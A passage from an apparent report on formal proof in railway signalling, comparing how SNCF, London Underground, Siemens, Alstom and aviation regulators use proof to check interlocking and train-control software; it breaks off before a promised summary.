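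The number of hypotheses matters too. Sabatier and Burdy note that if accidents must be rarer than one in a billion hours, each hypothesis must fail at least that rarely. When there are many hypotheses, each must fail even more rarely. If each of 100 hypotheses failed once in a billion hours and every failure caused an accident, there would be an accident every 10 million hours, which is a hundred times too often. In practice, many failures would do no harm.

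Trade secrets make the hypotheses harder to check. Sabatier and Burdy explain that hypotheses become easier to confirm as a proof goes deeper into the design. Confirming that "cancelling the route starts a delay" requires an investigation, while confirming that "the circuit follows this drawing" requires only an inspection. But a proof for interchangeable equipment cannot go far into any one design, because it also has to cover suppliers that have not yet won a contract. Its hypotheses therefore remain abstract, and the operator has to trust each supplier's evidence or obtain the right to inspect the software.

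A proof can also stop applying when equipment changes. A shorter vehicle, a faster train or a slower radio system could invalidate the track-circuit hypothesis even if the zone controller stayed the same. On line 8, new trains are due by 2029, and RATP's contract with Siemens includes an option for 30 years of maintenance. The two suppliers' announcements do not mention the Octys proof, so it is unclear whether anyone has rechecked its hypotheses for the new equipment.

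Assumptions about data are the easiest to recheck. ClearSy announced in *Safety at the core of Interoperability* (2026) that New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority, the parent of New York City Transit, had adopted the company's tool for checking configuration data. The tool applies 355 rules in a median time of 20 seconds, so the authority can repeat the checks whenever the data change. The Flushing proof had assumed that such data were correct, including the slopes recorded in the track database. Automated rules can find inconsistent values, but someone still has to compare the recorded slopes with the real track. The proof also assumed that a driver who restarts a failed train by hand will proceed slowly enough to stop within the distance they can see, and the tool cannot check that.

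## How SNCF and London Underground judged their suppliers

SNCF, the French national railway, set out to have its own engineers prove the safety of its interlockings, whereas New York City Transit had outsiders prove the safety of its CBTC. London Underground bought signalling from some of the same suppliers as RATP and New York, but there is no good evidence that it ever required a formal proof.

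### Why SNCF wanted its own check

SNCF was responsible for putting every interlocking on the French national network into service, although a separate body, RFF, owned the track. Antoni and Ammad, who both worked for SNCF, gave this responsibility as SNCF's reason for wanting to check computerised SIL 4 interlockings itself (*Formal validation method and tools for French computerized railway interlocking systems*, 2008). They wanted to know that an interlocking was always correct and safe on the French network. A supplier may sell one product to several railways with different signalling rules, so evidence that the product is sound in general does not show that it follows the French rules.

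Antoni and Ammad (2011) found little reassurance in the European standards. In *Practical formal validation method for interlocking systems*, they asked whether engineers had finally recognised that nobody can guarantee an absolute numerical safety target for software. They added that the methods in the CENELEC standard produce only a "probability" of achieving certain failure rates.

SNCF also had a financial reason. According to *Formal Validation Method and Tools for French Computerized Railway Interlocking Systems* (2009), testing an interlocking before it entered service took a long time, and the results could vary greatly. Tight budgets and more complex equipment were making thorough testing harder, just as France was planning to renew interlockings across the country. SNCF therefore risked testing a smaller share of each new interlocking's functions.

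### Trying every event in every state

The method in the 2009 article represents an interlocking as an interpreted Petri net. A Petri net is a diagram of circles, called places, that can hold tokens, which move between places when certain conditions hold. In an interpreted net, these conditions can include real inputs, such as a track circuit detecting a train. A move can also trigger a real output, such as a command to a signal. For the two crossing routes in the earlier example, a token might move from "A closed" to "A open" when someone requests A and "B closed" contains a token.

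Engineers then write and prove assertions, which are statements that must always be true. One assertion might be that "A open" and "B open" never hold tokens at the same time. The method covers both the specification and the software that implements it. Engineers also use it to look for superfluous conditions, which PERF's safety properties do not cover and which would make the interlocking refuse to open a safe route.

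SNCF expected the method to replace all indoor checks but none of the outdoor ones. A proof about the logic cannot show that an installer connected the right cable to the right signal.

Ammad, Maillot and Antoni (2007), in *Procédé de validation d'un système de contrôle/commande*, describe a closely related method, for which SNCF had applied for a European patent in June 2006. They argue that the usual tests cover only a sample of cases, because events can arrive in too many orders and at too many moments to test them all. They also note that engineers test with a simulator before testing on the real railway, where the timing is different, so good results in the simulator may not carry over.

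Their solution starts with the design of the interlocking. It may react to only one external event at a time and must finish before it takes the next. It must also settle into one of a finite number of stable states. The validation team then works as follows:

1. List the feared events, such as points in the wrong position.
2. Choose an initial stable state.
3. Simulate a single event and record the stable state that results.
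4. Continue until every possible event has been tried in every stable state.

If a feared event occurs at any stage, the team stops and declares the system unacceptable. If the system fails to settle after an event, the team raises an alert.

The two crossing routes show why this can be exhaustive. Suppose the only events are a request for either route and a cancellation of either route. The controller then has three stable states, and the table shows what each event leads to:

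| Current state | Request A | Request B | Cancel A | Cancel B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both closed | A open | B open | Both closed | Both closed |
| A open | A open | A open | Both closed | A open |
| B open | B open | B open | B open | Both closed |

These twelve simulations cover every possible history, because any longer history is a chain of the same steps. Testing every sequence of ten events would reveal nothing more and would take 4^10 runs, or just over a million.

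The design rule also removes the fault in the original example, where both routes opened because both requests arrived in the same cycle. Under the rule, the controller finishes opening A before it processes the request for B, and by then it has to refuse B.

Large stations are harder. If 40 routes could each be open or closed independently, there would be 2^40 combinations, about a trillion. Conflicts between routes rule out many of these, and Ammad and colleagues suggest simulating only subsets of the rest. Someone then has to justify the claim that the subsets leave out no dangerous combinations.

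The main drawback for a buyer is that this method, unlike PERF, works only on equipment designed for it. The interlocking must handle events one by one, which Ammad and colleagues admit may seem contrary to the whole idea of a real-time system. A buyer who wanted to use the method would have to put this design rule in the tender. The supplier would then have to follow the rule, but would not have to prove anything about the interlocking.

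### Who did the proving at SNCF

Most of the evidence suggests that SNCF meant to carry out the proofs itself. The 2009 article's stated aim was to give SNCF a validation method, and it called for infrastructure engineers to master formal methods. The patent application describes signalling logic written in a language that railway staff could understand and modify. SNCF's maintenance engineers wanted to be able to change an interlocking and validate the new version. RATP gained a similar ability for its Thales interlockings in 2011.

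An older episode also suggests that SNCF did not insist on proof from suppliers. When GEC Alsthom used B on a speed-control system for SNCF around 1990, it gave up part of the proof to meet deadlines. It could hardly have done that if SNCF had required a complete proof before accepting the system.

SNCF's engineers used formal methods on other equipment too. *Formal Verification for Validation of PSEEL's PLC Program* (Niang, Philippot and colleagues) describes work by SNCF's engineering department and the University of Reims on model checking for industrial controllers.

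SNCF also bought in expertise. In the summer of 2015, ClearSy began a system-level proof for SNCF, similar to those it had done in New York. On one of its projects after New York, the design was at such an early stage that ClearSy could not prove every possible solution, so it started by defining the terms for later proofs. This was probably the SNCF project, since RATP's Octys was already in service. ClearSy's engineers noted that a finished design is easier to prove, but its flaws are harder to correct.

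All this is better evidence of what SNCF intended than of what it achieved. The 2009 article describes shorter tests and wider coverage as expected benefits. RATP reported that PERF found dangerous bugs every time it was used, but there is no known similar report from SNCF, so it is hard to tell how much SNCF's method added to ordinary testing.

### ARGOS

SNCF Réseau is replacing its mechanical, electromechanical and electrical interlockings with a new generation of computer interlockings called ARGOS. It launched the project in 2018 as an innovation partnership, a procedure in which a public buyer pays suppliers to develop a product that does not yet exist and can then buy the result without a new tender.

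Thales's *Argos innovation partnership*, a joint announcement with the other companies, describes an 18-month research phase involving 35 experts from SNCF Réseau and 115 from industry. A development phase planned to last 30 months came next, followed by a 15-year contract to install the equipment. SNCF Réseau kept three suppliers for the development phase: Alstom, a group led by Thales and a group led by Hitachi Rail. Hitachi has since taken over Thales's signalling business, and Compagnie des Signaux now leads Hitachi's former group.

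The companies expected the first interlockings to enter service at the end of 2023. Reports disagree about which one was first:

- Smith (2025), in *Argos system brought into use by Hitachi Rail*, reported in April 2025 that Hitachi's system was in use at a pilot site.
- SNCF's *Our interlocking systems are going digital* gives the title to the 20-kilometre line between Réding and Saverne, where ARGOS started on 23 November 2025. So does Systra's *Successful commissioning of the first ARGOS digital interlocking* (2025). Systra is a member of the group that equipped this line.
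- Railway News' *Alstom Completes ARGOS Digital Interlocking at Montbard France* (2026) calls Alstom's interlocking the first in France.

This is probably because each supplier developed its own product and so had its own first site. Even the earliest was more than a year late.

The clearest evidence of formal proof in ARGOS is an SNCF job advertisement for an engineer to specify, design and check ARGOS interlockings and to demonstrate their safety by formal proof. The engineer would use proof to validate new signalling principles and functions, as well as individual installations. The engineer would work closely with the suppliers, but SNCF's own staff would do the proofs.

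SNCF reportedly required HLL, the modelling language that RATP uses for PERF, in the ARGOS tender. The requirement does not appear in SNCF's own account of the project or in the suppliers' joint announcement. If SNCF did require HLL, the clause would, much like one requiring access to models, give SNCF something its proof tools could read. SNCF could also write the safety properties of French signalling once and, with some adaptation, check all three products against them. This would be a good reason for SNCF to do the proving itself instead of paying three suppliers to do it separately.

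Railway Pro's *First ARGOS digital interlocking enters service in France* credits Systra with signalling design, engineering support and on-site testing, so a supplier group did at least part of the validation. SNCF puts the investment at €90 million and cites reductions of 15% in costs and 30% in deployment time, but gives no figures for properties proved or faults found.

Judging by its plans, SNCF is therefore an operator that does the proof itself. It is unknown whether SNCF has ever rejected an interlocking because a proof failed. Its 2026 notice for yard interlockings does not mention proof.

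### Did London Underground require proof?

Duggan, the Siemens engineer, left London Underground off his list of buyers that require formal proof by contract. He gave the list only as examples, so the omission doesn't prove that London had no such requirement. But he drew the list generously enough to include RATP, his article in Rail Engineer promotes formal proof to British readers, and Siemens was a major supplier to London Underground. If London had required proof, he would probably have known and had good reason to mention it.

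*Victoria Line Upgrade 2 Signalling System Modifications*, a London Underground contract with Siemens, sets out work to help the line run 36 trains an hour for longer at peak times. It makes Siemens the "design authority", responsible for the safety integrity of the design. Siemens must comply with EN 50128, EN 50129 and London Underground's own signalling standards, and must provide safety cases, verification and validation reports, and an independent safety assessment.

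The contract's list of assurance documents does not include a formal proof, and a supplier can comply with EN 50128 without one. The contract also lists the grounds on which London Underground's project manager may reject a design, such as failure to comply with the contract, the law or the standards, but the lack of a proof is not one of them. A project manager who wanted a proof would have had to change the requirements, presumably at London Underground's expense.

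London Underground removed parts of this document before publishing it, including its detailed requirements, so the missing text could include a requirement for proof. The requirement could also be in one of the standards to which the contract refers, most likely those on interlockings or the design of safety signalling. According to the contract's history of these two standards, London Underground revised them between 2000 and 2012 without technical changes. If they did not require proof in 2000, when few suppliers could have provided it, they did not require it in 2012 either.

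A demand for formal proof could also appear in London Underground's *Signalling and Signalling Control* (2019), a standard for engineers who define the requirements of a new system, which is the right stage to ask for one. But neither the contract's list of assurance documents nor Duggan's article mentions such a demand, so London Underground probably judged its suppliers by other means.

London Underground arranged some access to what it bought. Its *Framework Agreement for Signalling Equipment, Services and Software Support* (2020) with Siemens includes two escrow agreements. In escrow, a third party holds material such as source code and releases it in agreed circumstances, for example if the supplier goes out of business. If Siemens can no longer make a piece of equipment, it must also propose ways to reduce the harm, which may include handing over drawings and a licence to have the equipment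 made elsewhere. These terms protect London Underground against losing its supplier, but to prove anything about the software, an operator would need access while the supplier was still selling it.

### The Central line and the right to refuse

Until the end of the 1980s, London Underground designed and installed its own signalling and bought only the equipment. In 1989 it put the resignalling of the Central line out to competitive tender, and for the first time the contract included design and installation. London Underground rewrote its specification so that more companies could bid, but only two did, and the contract went to Westinghouse, the company it had originally expected to use. Connor's account in *London Underground Signalling* is based partly on his time as the project's internal client.

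By then London Underground was also losing the people who could judge Westinghouse's work. After the fire at King's Cross station in 1987, new managers without railway experience reorganised the engineering departments. The staff shrank by 20% within three years. Many long-serving people accepted generous severance payments and joined consultancies, which then sold their expertise back to London Underground. Most of the roughly 200 people on the Central line project team came from consultancies. The project manager was a civil engineer who openly criticised the signal engineers' insistence on safety requirements.

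Work started at West Ruislip, at the western end of the line, on 24 August 1991. The project team had asked to close the station for five weeks but reluctantly accepted nine days. During the first commissioning work, engineers found wrong-side failures, which leave the equipment in a dangerous state instead of a safe one. The operating staff refused to accept the system. The work ended on 10 December, after 108 days.

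This refusal is the best example of London Underground using its power as a buyer. The failures were visible during commissioning, so it did not need a proof, a laboratory or a special clause. But this power was limited, because staff have no grounds to refuse a system with a fault that has not yet appeared. The supplier's tests had missed SACEM's faults, for example.

Formal proof would not necessarily have prevented the trouble at West Ruislip. The interlocking installed there in 1991 used relays, and London Underground did not begin to replace it with a computerised one until 1998. A proof can cover relay circuits, as the Swedish examples show, but it cannot find a wire connected to the wrong terminal. Connor does not explain what caused the failures, but he notes that the installers were unfamiliar with both the work and the railway, which makes installation errors at least as plausible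 as errors of logic.

Asking for formal proof would also have been unusual. Duggan recalls in Rail Engineer that British industry guidance from the early 1990s only "recommended" proof for software at SIL 3 and 4, and that most methods did not support automatic proof. London Underground was also struggling to manage even an ordinary contract.

London Underground handled the later stages more cautiously. It first had drivers follow speed targets shown in the cab, with automatic train protection (ATP) as a safeguard. It introduced automatic driving in December 1999 on a short, simple section between Gants Hill and Wanstead, then extended it piece by piece until 2004. Even so, automatic trains overran platforms and red signals, and engineers needed more than a year to bring the overruns under control.

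### A safety case for a railway that keeps changing

The Victoria line had been automatic since the 1960s and needed a new system by the 2000s. *Safety Case Approach for the Victoria Line Re-signalling Project* (Storey, 2012) describes how Invensys Rail, now part of Siemens, worked with London Underground and the train builder Bombardier to replace the old signalling. Their main evidence was a safety case, which is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

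To avoid long closures, the companies installed the new system over the old one in stages. For a time, hybrid signalling controlled old and new trains on the same line. The safety argument had to hold at every stage, so the engineers also had to track hazards that existed only during the transition.

A safety case can include a formal proof, but buyers differ in what evidence they will accept that the software never does something dangerous. On the second Victoria line upgrade, London Underground's signalling staff reviewed the supplier's designs, a Signalling Safety Review Panel approved equipment where necessary, and an independent assessor gave an opinion. Experienced reviewers can find errors that a proof would miss, such as a false assumption about how drivers behave, but they cannot check every combination of inputs.

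Staged operation exposes the equipment to real trains, staff and weather, while a proof has to rely on assumptions about them. But it mainly reveals faults that occur often. A fault that causes an accident only when two requests arrive in the same fraction of a second could go undiscovered for years.

### The Four Lines programme

London Underground's current signalling programme, the Four Lines Modernisation, is much larger. According to Hitachi Rail, it covers 310 kilometres of track, 113 stations and 40% of the network, and introduces CBTC in 14 separate areas on the Circle, District, Hammersmith & City and Metropolitan lines. Hitachi does not mention formal proof. It describes its work around the Neasden depot as the most difficult stage so far, where the new system had to work with old interlockings and engineers ran live tests of its connection to the Jubilee line's signalling.

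The way London Underground chose the supplier also makes it unlikely that it demanded costly proof. Connor writes in the last article of his series that London Underground had planned to use the Victoria line's system on these lines but rejected it as too expensive. Bombardier offered to do the job for half the price but could not complete it. Connor blames this decision for more than five years of delay and millions of pounds of wasted work. Thales took over, and its signalling business later became part of Hitachi Rail.

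London bought CBTC from Thales, which also supplied New York's Flushing line, but no proof comparable to New York's has come to light. The New York proof could not be reused in London without rechecking its assumptions. But Thales had shown that it could cooperate with such a proof, so unwillingness on its part is not a good explanation for the lack of one in London.

The shortage of expertise has continued. TfL, London Underground's parent body, wanted outside signalling engineers for supporting work around the new system on the District line's Wimbledon branch. TfL had kept this work for itself rather than including it in the main supplier's contract, but it wrote in its contract documents that the necessary skills were "not readily available internally".

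### How much expertise a buyer needs

Connor concludes from the London projects that an operator must keep its own expertise to control safety and judge whether it is getting value for money. The contrast with Paris supports him. RATP set up its software laboratory in 1990, at about the time London Underground was paying experienced engineers to leave. By the time London Underground might have asked for proofs, it had fewer people who could write the properties to be proved or judge a counterexample.

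But a lack of expertise cannot be the whole explanation. London Underground's signal engineers still had enough influence on the Jubilee and Northern lines to get many changes made to SelTrac, an established system. They wanted it to follow their traditional standards, and they added a backup system for detecting trains. Connor regards the backup as expensive and unnecessary, and believes that the changes caused delays. Engineers at RATP and SNCF used their influence over suppliers to ask for mathematical evidence instead.

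A buyer can hire people to do the proof, as New York did, but someone on its own staff has to decide that a proof is worth having and insist that the supplier cooperate. One person's decision led RATP to fund Atelier B. At SNCF, Antoni and Ammad were arguing for proof more than a decade before ARGOS entered service. No one with a comparable role appears in the accounts of London's projects.

London Underground had less evidence about rare software faults when it accepted its systems, but this does not show that London's lines are less safe than those in Paris. Comparing their safety would require accident and failure data for similar systems over many years.

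Keeping some expertise in-house seems inexpensive compared with the projects. SNCF offered its ARGOS engineer between €45,000 and €55,000 a year and preferred, but did not require, experience of formal proof. At €50,000 each, a team of ten would earn €7.5 million over the 15 years of the ARGOS installation contract, or about 8% of what SNCF reports was invested in developing the technology. Tools, training and other employment costs would add to that, but the sum is still small for a buyer that would otherwise have to rely on three suppliers' assurances that their software is safe.

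## Markets where suppliers or regulators lead

If pressure from operators brought formal proof into signalling, proof should have arrived later, or not at all, where operators did not ask for it. London Underground fits this pattern, but a single metro is weak evidence. Britain's main lines are a better test, because a supplier there kept returning to proof although its main customer apparently did not require it. Civil aviation is another better test, because aircraft manufacturers must satisfy a regulator about their software and airlines have little say.

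### Siemens tries again

Siemens (then Invensys Rail) returned to formal proof several years after its failed 2001 trial, mainly because of a new product. The second version of its Westrace interlocking could hold ten times as much configuration data as the first, which left more room for errors. Siemens also hoped to use it for modular signalling, a standardised design for simpler lines, on the tracks of Network Rail, which manages Britain's main lines.

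The company used Prover Technology's tools to build a prototype for the line from Shrewsbury to Crewe. Pete Duggan of Siemens explained the process in Rail Engineer in 2017. Engineers write one library of design, test and safety rules for a railway's signalling. For each site, they enter the track plan and a list matching each function to a variable name. The tools then generate the interlocking's data, the test cases and the site's safety requirements, simulate the result and try to prove it safe.

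The whole process took less than 40 minutes for the Shrewsbury to Crewe line. That excludes setup, during which engineers from Siemens and Prover Technology rewrote the safety requirements several times. The prototype also treated the line as a single interlocking, although the real line has three. The speed is most useful for later changes, because engineers can alter the layout or a signalling rule and repeat the process within an hour.

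Siemens did not require trust in the tools that generated the data and gave them no safety rating. Its existing tools compiled the data, converted them back and compared the two versions before a separate proof tool checked the result. John McDermid, a University of York professor who assessed the process, praised this strategy but warned that formal methods "are not a panacea".

Proof first replaced testing on a contract for a metro outside Britain. Siemens tested the first three versions of the data conventionally, checked the fourth only with the proof tool, and planned to check later changes by proof alone. Duggan does not name the metro, but it may belong to one of the operators he lists as requiring proof. If so, buyer demand contributed to this success. In Britain, 16 years after the first trial, Siemens was running the proof tool alongside traditional testing on one modular interlocking.

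### Fifteen years of work with Swansea University

Siemens also worked with computer scientists at Swansea University from 2007. While the business was still called Invensys Rail, James, Lawrence and colleagues proposed in *Verification of solid state interlocking programs* that a proof step be added between writing an interlocking program and testing it. Testers ran each program on a rig that simulated the railway, then returned it for correction and retested it as many times as necessary. Proof would catch many errors before this expensive cycle began, though safety would still depend on the tests.

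Network Rail's rules for investment projects limited what the supplier could gain from formal proof. The rules divided projects into phases, in which the track plan and routes came first and a signalling company then did the detailed design. The company could add a proof step to its own work, but the program still had to pass all the prescribed tests. Proof could therefore save rounds of testing but could not replace the final round.

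The programs are written in ladder logic, a graphical language that looks like a relay circuit. Each line, called a rung, calculates one yes/no variable. Early versions of the Swansea tool could not handle whole programs, so the researchers used slicing. To check that two signals are never green together, the tool starts with the rungs that set those signals, adds the rungs that set any variable they use, and continues until it finds no more. Ignoring the remaining rungs does not affect the answer. On two small interlockings, slicing cut the average number of rungs from 331 to 60 in one and from 238 to 25 in the other.

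*Software Model Checking of Interlocking Programs*, by James, Moller and Roggenbach, reports that by 2022 this work had given Siemens a working tool that covered about 350 safety principles, taken from industry standards and the company's own test objectives. Engineers had tried it on about ten interlockings, the largest with 12,000 rungs and 75,000 variables, and each interlocking took about two hours. The tool found mistakes that Siemens considered impossible to detect by testing.

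Between 35% and 40% of the properties of a typical interlocking remained undecided, because induction failed on them and a search from the initial state found no violation within a practical number of cycles. A Swansea student then tried IC3, an algorithm that gradually works out which states the program can never reach, and it decided each property in less than a second. A buyer should be wary of a supplier who blames the signalling software for a long list of undecided properties, since another algorithm may settle them.

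About 15 years after the collaboration began, the research team at Siemens was convinced, but the company had not yet committed to the tool. James and colleagues wrote that a formal business case "remains to be made". They planned to run the tool in parallel with normal projects to measure its costs and benefits, and they hoped that rail authorities would one day accept its proofs as evidence for certification.

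### SafeCap and a new requirement

SafeCap started as a research tool at Newcastle University and became a commercial one with help from signalling engineers at Systra. It checks data for Solid State Interlocking (SSI), which British Rail and two suppliers developed in the 1980s. SSI is still the most common computer interlocking on Britain's main lines. Engineers can use SafeCap without learning any mathematics, because it reads their data in the original language and reports problems in the same terms.

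*Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) explains the method. For each signalling principle and each way the program can change its state, SafeCap tries to prove that the change preserves the principle. It does not have to visit the interlocking's states, which may number around 2^2000. One interlocking with 140 routes had 55 principles and 11,078 possible changes, which made about 609,000 small proofs and took 37 seconds in all. A more complicated interlocking needed about 6.2 million proofs and took less than four and a half minutes.

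The tool fails to prove fewer than one in 10,000 of the provable statements. For the interlocking with 140 routes, that could still produce up to 60 false alarms, so a signalling engineer has to sort the results. Some results are plain errors, and others are deliberate exceptions, such as letting a train couple to the front of another. The most interesting are what Iliasov and colleagues call vulnerabilities, where the data are safe only because of something elsewhere in the program.

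For example, a train's route over a set of points may consist of several short sections, which the interlocking locks together and releases in order. To save processing power, the program may check only that the last section is free before it moves the points, since the others must already be free. This is safe until someone changes the order of release, perhaps years later and for an unrelated reason. An ordinary test of the current data would pass, and the engineer who makes the change may not know that the check relies on the old order.

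By 2022 SafeCap had checked 26 British interlockings from several suppliers. Six of these checks were trials, in which it consistently found known errors, some planted on purpose, in minutes instead of the weeks manual checks would take. An earlier article in Rail Engineer reports that trials on data not in service also revealed errors nobody had known about. The types of error found would have let points move under a train.

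The other 20 were paid work on live projects, which shows that there was demand in Britain. The first commercial jobs came in response to "a new UK industry requirement for automated verification". Iliasov and colleagues do not say who imposed the requirement, but Network Rail was probably involved, because it led the cross-industry group that approved SafeCap for use. The requirement was for automation, which a company's existing standard had long proposed, and proof was one way to meet it.

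Even then, engineers used SafeCap only as advice and continued all their manual checks and tests, so an error it missed would leave the railway no worse off than before. The developers were preparing a safety case that would allow suppliers to drop some of this manual work. Under European rules on risk assessment, that would be a much bigger change, because a dangerous error that the tool missed might then reach the railway. The suppliers, not Network Rail, would decide whether to drop the work.

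SafeCap is still in use. *The SafeCap trajectory* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes a large number of commercial projects, and *Configurable Interlocking Verification* (Iliasov, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) describes a substantial number of live ones. The developers now maintain several overlapping sets of properties, because railways follow different standards and the standards change. *Proof Semantics of Railway Interlocking* (Laibinis, Iliasov and Romanovsky, 2025) uses a proof assistant to formalise the rules behind the tool, which should help a safety case. No count later than the 26 was found, nor any evidence that SafeCap has replaced manual tests.

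Network Rail, meanwhile, had trouble as a buyer of software. In October 2017, trains on the Cambrian Coast line in Wales ran without temporary speed restrictions because the signalling system had failed to send them. Accident investigators recommended that Network Rail write a mandatory safety assurance procedure for staff acting as the client for high-integrity software. Stewart (2023) was still reporting on that recommendation in a letter for the rail regulator more than five years after the incident, by which time RATP had run a laboratory for this kind of work for over 30 years.

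### Proof as a way to save money

Alstom had commercial reasons for extending proof to its interlockings. It had used B for ATP but not for interlockings, whose logic descended from old relay circuits. Only a few highly skilled people could check that logic, and their knowledge was hard to preserve. Engineers tested it on imaginary stations designed to include as many situations as possible, but nobody could be sure that they had included every dangerous one.

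According to ter Beek and colleagues, Alstom has used Systerel's proof tool on interlockings for metros in Amsterdam, Lusail and Guadalajara. Its engineers wrote 114 safety properties and needed 533 lemmas to prove them. They found three errors in the data and one in the interlocking's principles, which arose in an unlikely situation. They expected proof to replace the safety tests, which made up about 30% of all the tests required. Alstom had to change how it checked interlockings but not how it designed them.

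Siemens reached a similar conclusion about B on the Canarsie line in New York. Its team had first seen the method as an extra burden but found that it cost less overall, from specification to certification, than conventional development. This is a supplier's own judgement of a method it had already adopted, and it is more favourable than RATP's finding on Météor that the costs were about equal. Both findings can be true because the Canarsie team had better tools and could reuse earlier work.

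Canadian Pacific, a private freight railway, used formal proof without requiring it from a signalling supplier. It ordered tools for its own interlocking software in 2010, according to Prover Technology's *Canadian Pacific Standardizes on Prover iLock for Interlocking System Design*. The tools generate the code, prove it safe and test its functions for three types of controller from two manufacturers. Engineers can then find faults at a desk instead of in a factory or beside the track, and the software is consistent from one junction to the next.

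Railway Technology's *Canadian Pacific Extends Licensing of Prover iLock for Interlocking System Development* reports that the railway extended its licence to 2025 and gained the right for its consultants to use the tools. Both announcements come from Prover Technology, and neither gives a figure for the savings, but Canadian Pacific presumably found the tools worth the price, since it renewed the licence after years of use. Duggan adds that Canadian Pacific replaced its old process directly, without the gradual introduction that Siemens chose in Britain.

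### How aviation rewards proof without requiring it

DO-178C, published in 2011, is the standard that manufacturers normally follow to get civil airborne software certified in America and Europe. It sorts software into five levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure has no effect on safety. It lists the objectives for each level, with 71 for level A. For instance, a manufacturer has to show that the code does what its detailed requirements specify, and usually does this with reviews and tests.

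Level A testing is demanding. For each decision in the code, the tests must show that every condition can change the outcome by itself. A decision with ten yes/no conditions needs at least 11 tests. That is far fewer than the 1,024 possible combinations, but a flight-control program contains thousands of decisions, and engineers may have to repeat many of the tests after a change.

DO-333, a supplement from the same year, lets a manufacturer use formal analysis to meet many of these objectives in place of reviews and tests. The authorities accept this under certain conditions:

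- The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning.
- The manufacturer must justify that the method is sound, which means that it never reports a property as true when it may be false.
- The manufacturer must describe and justify every assumption.

A proof does not execute the code, so the manufacturer cannot measure test coverage in the usual way. If proof replaces the tests, the supplement asks the manufacturer to show instead that the proof covers each requirement completely and that the requirements specify what should happen for every possible input. The manufacturer also has to look for code that serves no requirement and for unintended data flows. The check on inputs would expose a missing case, but not a requirement that specifies the wrong behaviour for a case.

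Some tests remain compulsory. Engineers who prove a property of the source code must also show that it still holds after compilation, and they must run the software on the real computer. But a proof can remove the need for other work that the manufacturer would have to pay for.

Airbus did this before the supplement existed. The previous standard, DO-178B, treated formal methods as an alternative that a manufacturer had to agree with the authorities case by case. Airbus replaced tests of individual functions with proofs for part of the A380's critical software. Its tool, Caveat, came from the French atomic energy commission and was based on Hoare's method, which GEC Alsthom had applied largely by hand on SACEM.

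Airbus also used Astrée, a program from the École normale supérieure in Paris that searches for errors such as division by zero or a number too large for its storage. In 2003 Astrée proved that no such errors could occur in the A340's primary flight-control software, which had 132,000 lines of code. The analysis took 80 minutes on an ordinary computer. Airbus then applied Astrée to the A380 before the aircraft's first flight in 2005.

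No airline is known to have asked for formal proof. Airbus wanted to avoid expensive tests, and its regulator was willing to accept proof instead. An Airbus engineer, Hervé Delseny, then helped write the guidance for everyone else. This suggests that the regulator followed Airbus as much as it led.

The European railway standard gives suppliers less credit for proof, because at SIL 4 it requires testing even if they add a proof. Suppliers have still dropped some tests, as Matra did on Météor, but they have to persuade an assessor or a customer each time. SafeCap's developers faced the same obstacle, since doing proof on top of the usual tests raises a supplier's costs unless it finds enough errors early.

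### What changes when someone else is in charge

The arrangements differ in more than who starts the process:

| | Operator leads (RATP) | Supplier leads (Siemens, Alstom) | Regulator leads (aviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the properties? | The operator's assessors | The supplier, mostly from railway standards | The manufacturer, subject to the regulator's review |
| Who pays? | The operator pays for its tools and assessors | The supplier, sometimes with a university's help | The manufacturer |
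| Who sees the evidence? | The operator | The supplier and its assessor | The manufacturer and the regulator |
| What happens after an update? | The operator repeats the proofs before acceptance | The supplier decides whether to repeat them | The manufacturer must recheck whatever the change affects |
| How far does it spread? | To the suppliers' other customers | Slowly, from one product to the next | Any manufacturer may use it, but none has to |

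Suppliers have the most discretion in choosing which properties to check. The Swansea tool sometimes reported outputs that flipped to the wrong value for a single cycle. Siemens's engineers were not very concerned, because the flip was too quick to observe on the railway, and the researchers added an option to ignore it. James and colleagues advise using the option only after careful thought. The engineers may well be right, but whether the flips can be ignored depends on how fast the connected equipment reacts. An operator that buys that equipment separately would want to know if someone had decided to ignore them.

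A library of formal safety rules is specific to one railway, so a supplier cannot simply reuse the British one in Canada and has to recover the cost of each library from that railway's orders. Suppose a library costs £2 million to write and proof then saves £40,000 on each interlocking. The supplier needs orders for 50 interlockings to recover its money. If three suppliers share the market equally and each writes its own library, the railway has to order 150 interlockings before they all break even, and the suppliers will have formalised the same rules three times. If the operator writes one library and gives it to every supplier, the savings cover the cost after 50 interlockings.

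These figures are invented, but the problem they illustrate helps explain why Siemens took so long. Duggan says starting a project is labour-intensive, and the SafeCap article in Rail Engineer attributes the limited use of formal methods to the high initial costs of training, specification and licences. No supplier could count on enough orders to recover those costs. A contract that requires proof makes orders more certain, and an operator with several suppliers has good reason to pay for the library itself.

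An aircraft manufacturer sends the regulator its plans and a summary of the results, and the regulator can inspect the rest. Airlines get less information and normally rely on the certificate. This works reasonably well because the regulator has its own specialists and can refuse to certify the aircraft. A railway's assessor cannot insist on formal proof, so an operator that wants it cannot rely on the certificate alone.

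### Other explanations for the railway record

Formal proof may have taken hold in railways partly because it suits interlocking logic, and not only because operators demanded it. An interlocking works in cycles, most of its variables are either true or false, and each safety property depends on only a small part of the program, which is why slicing works so well. These features help explain why SafeCap can check a large junction in minutes.

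But it does not explain why Paris came first, because SACEM and Météor were mainly ATP systems, which calculate with speeds and distances, and their proofs took a great deal of human effort. It also does not explain the difference between countries, because British interlockings were no less suitable than Swedish ones. Immature tools contributed to the failure of the 2001 trial, but they are only part of the answer. Ter Beek and colleagues report that Prover Technology and its predecessor were already supplying commercial tools for checking interlockings in the 1990s.

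Another explanation is that France had the right researchers and companies. The evidence from Alstom and Airbus cannot rule this out, since both had French experts nearby and used French tools. But the British evidence suggests that good researchers were not enough. Hoare was British, and Oxford was the main home of Z, the notation that preceded B. Swansea and Newcastle both had groups working on interlockings. Yet by 2017 proof on Britain's main lines had got no further than prototypes and parallel trials.

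French tool companies are also partly a result of demand. ClearSy grew out of work on Atelier B that RATP had funded, so firms like it are not an independent cause. Caveat and Astrée are exceptions, because they grew out of public research and aviation.

Having a few suppliers serve a few large public operators may also have helped. Such an operator places big orders and deals with the same engineers for decades, so it can afford to invest in a method. Ter Beek and colleagues describe railways as a formerly protected market of national operators and national manufacturers. But Britain's market was concentrated too. British Rail developed SSI with only two suppliers, and London Underground was a large public buyer with few bidders. A concentrated market gives an operator the power to demand proof but doesn't ensure that it will.

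The cases line up as follows:

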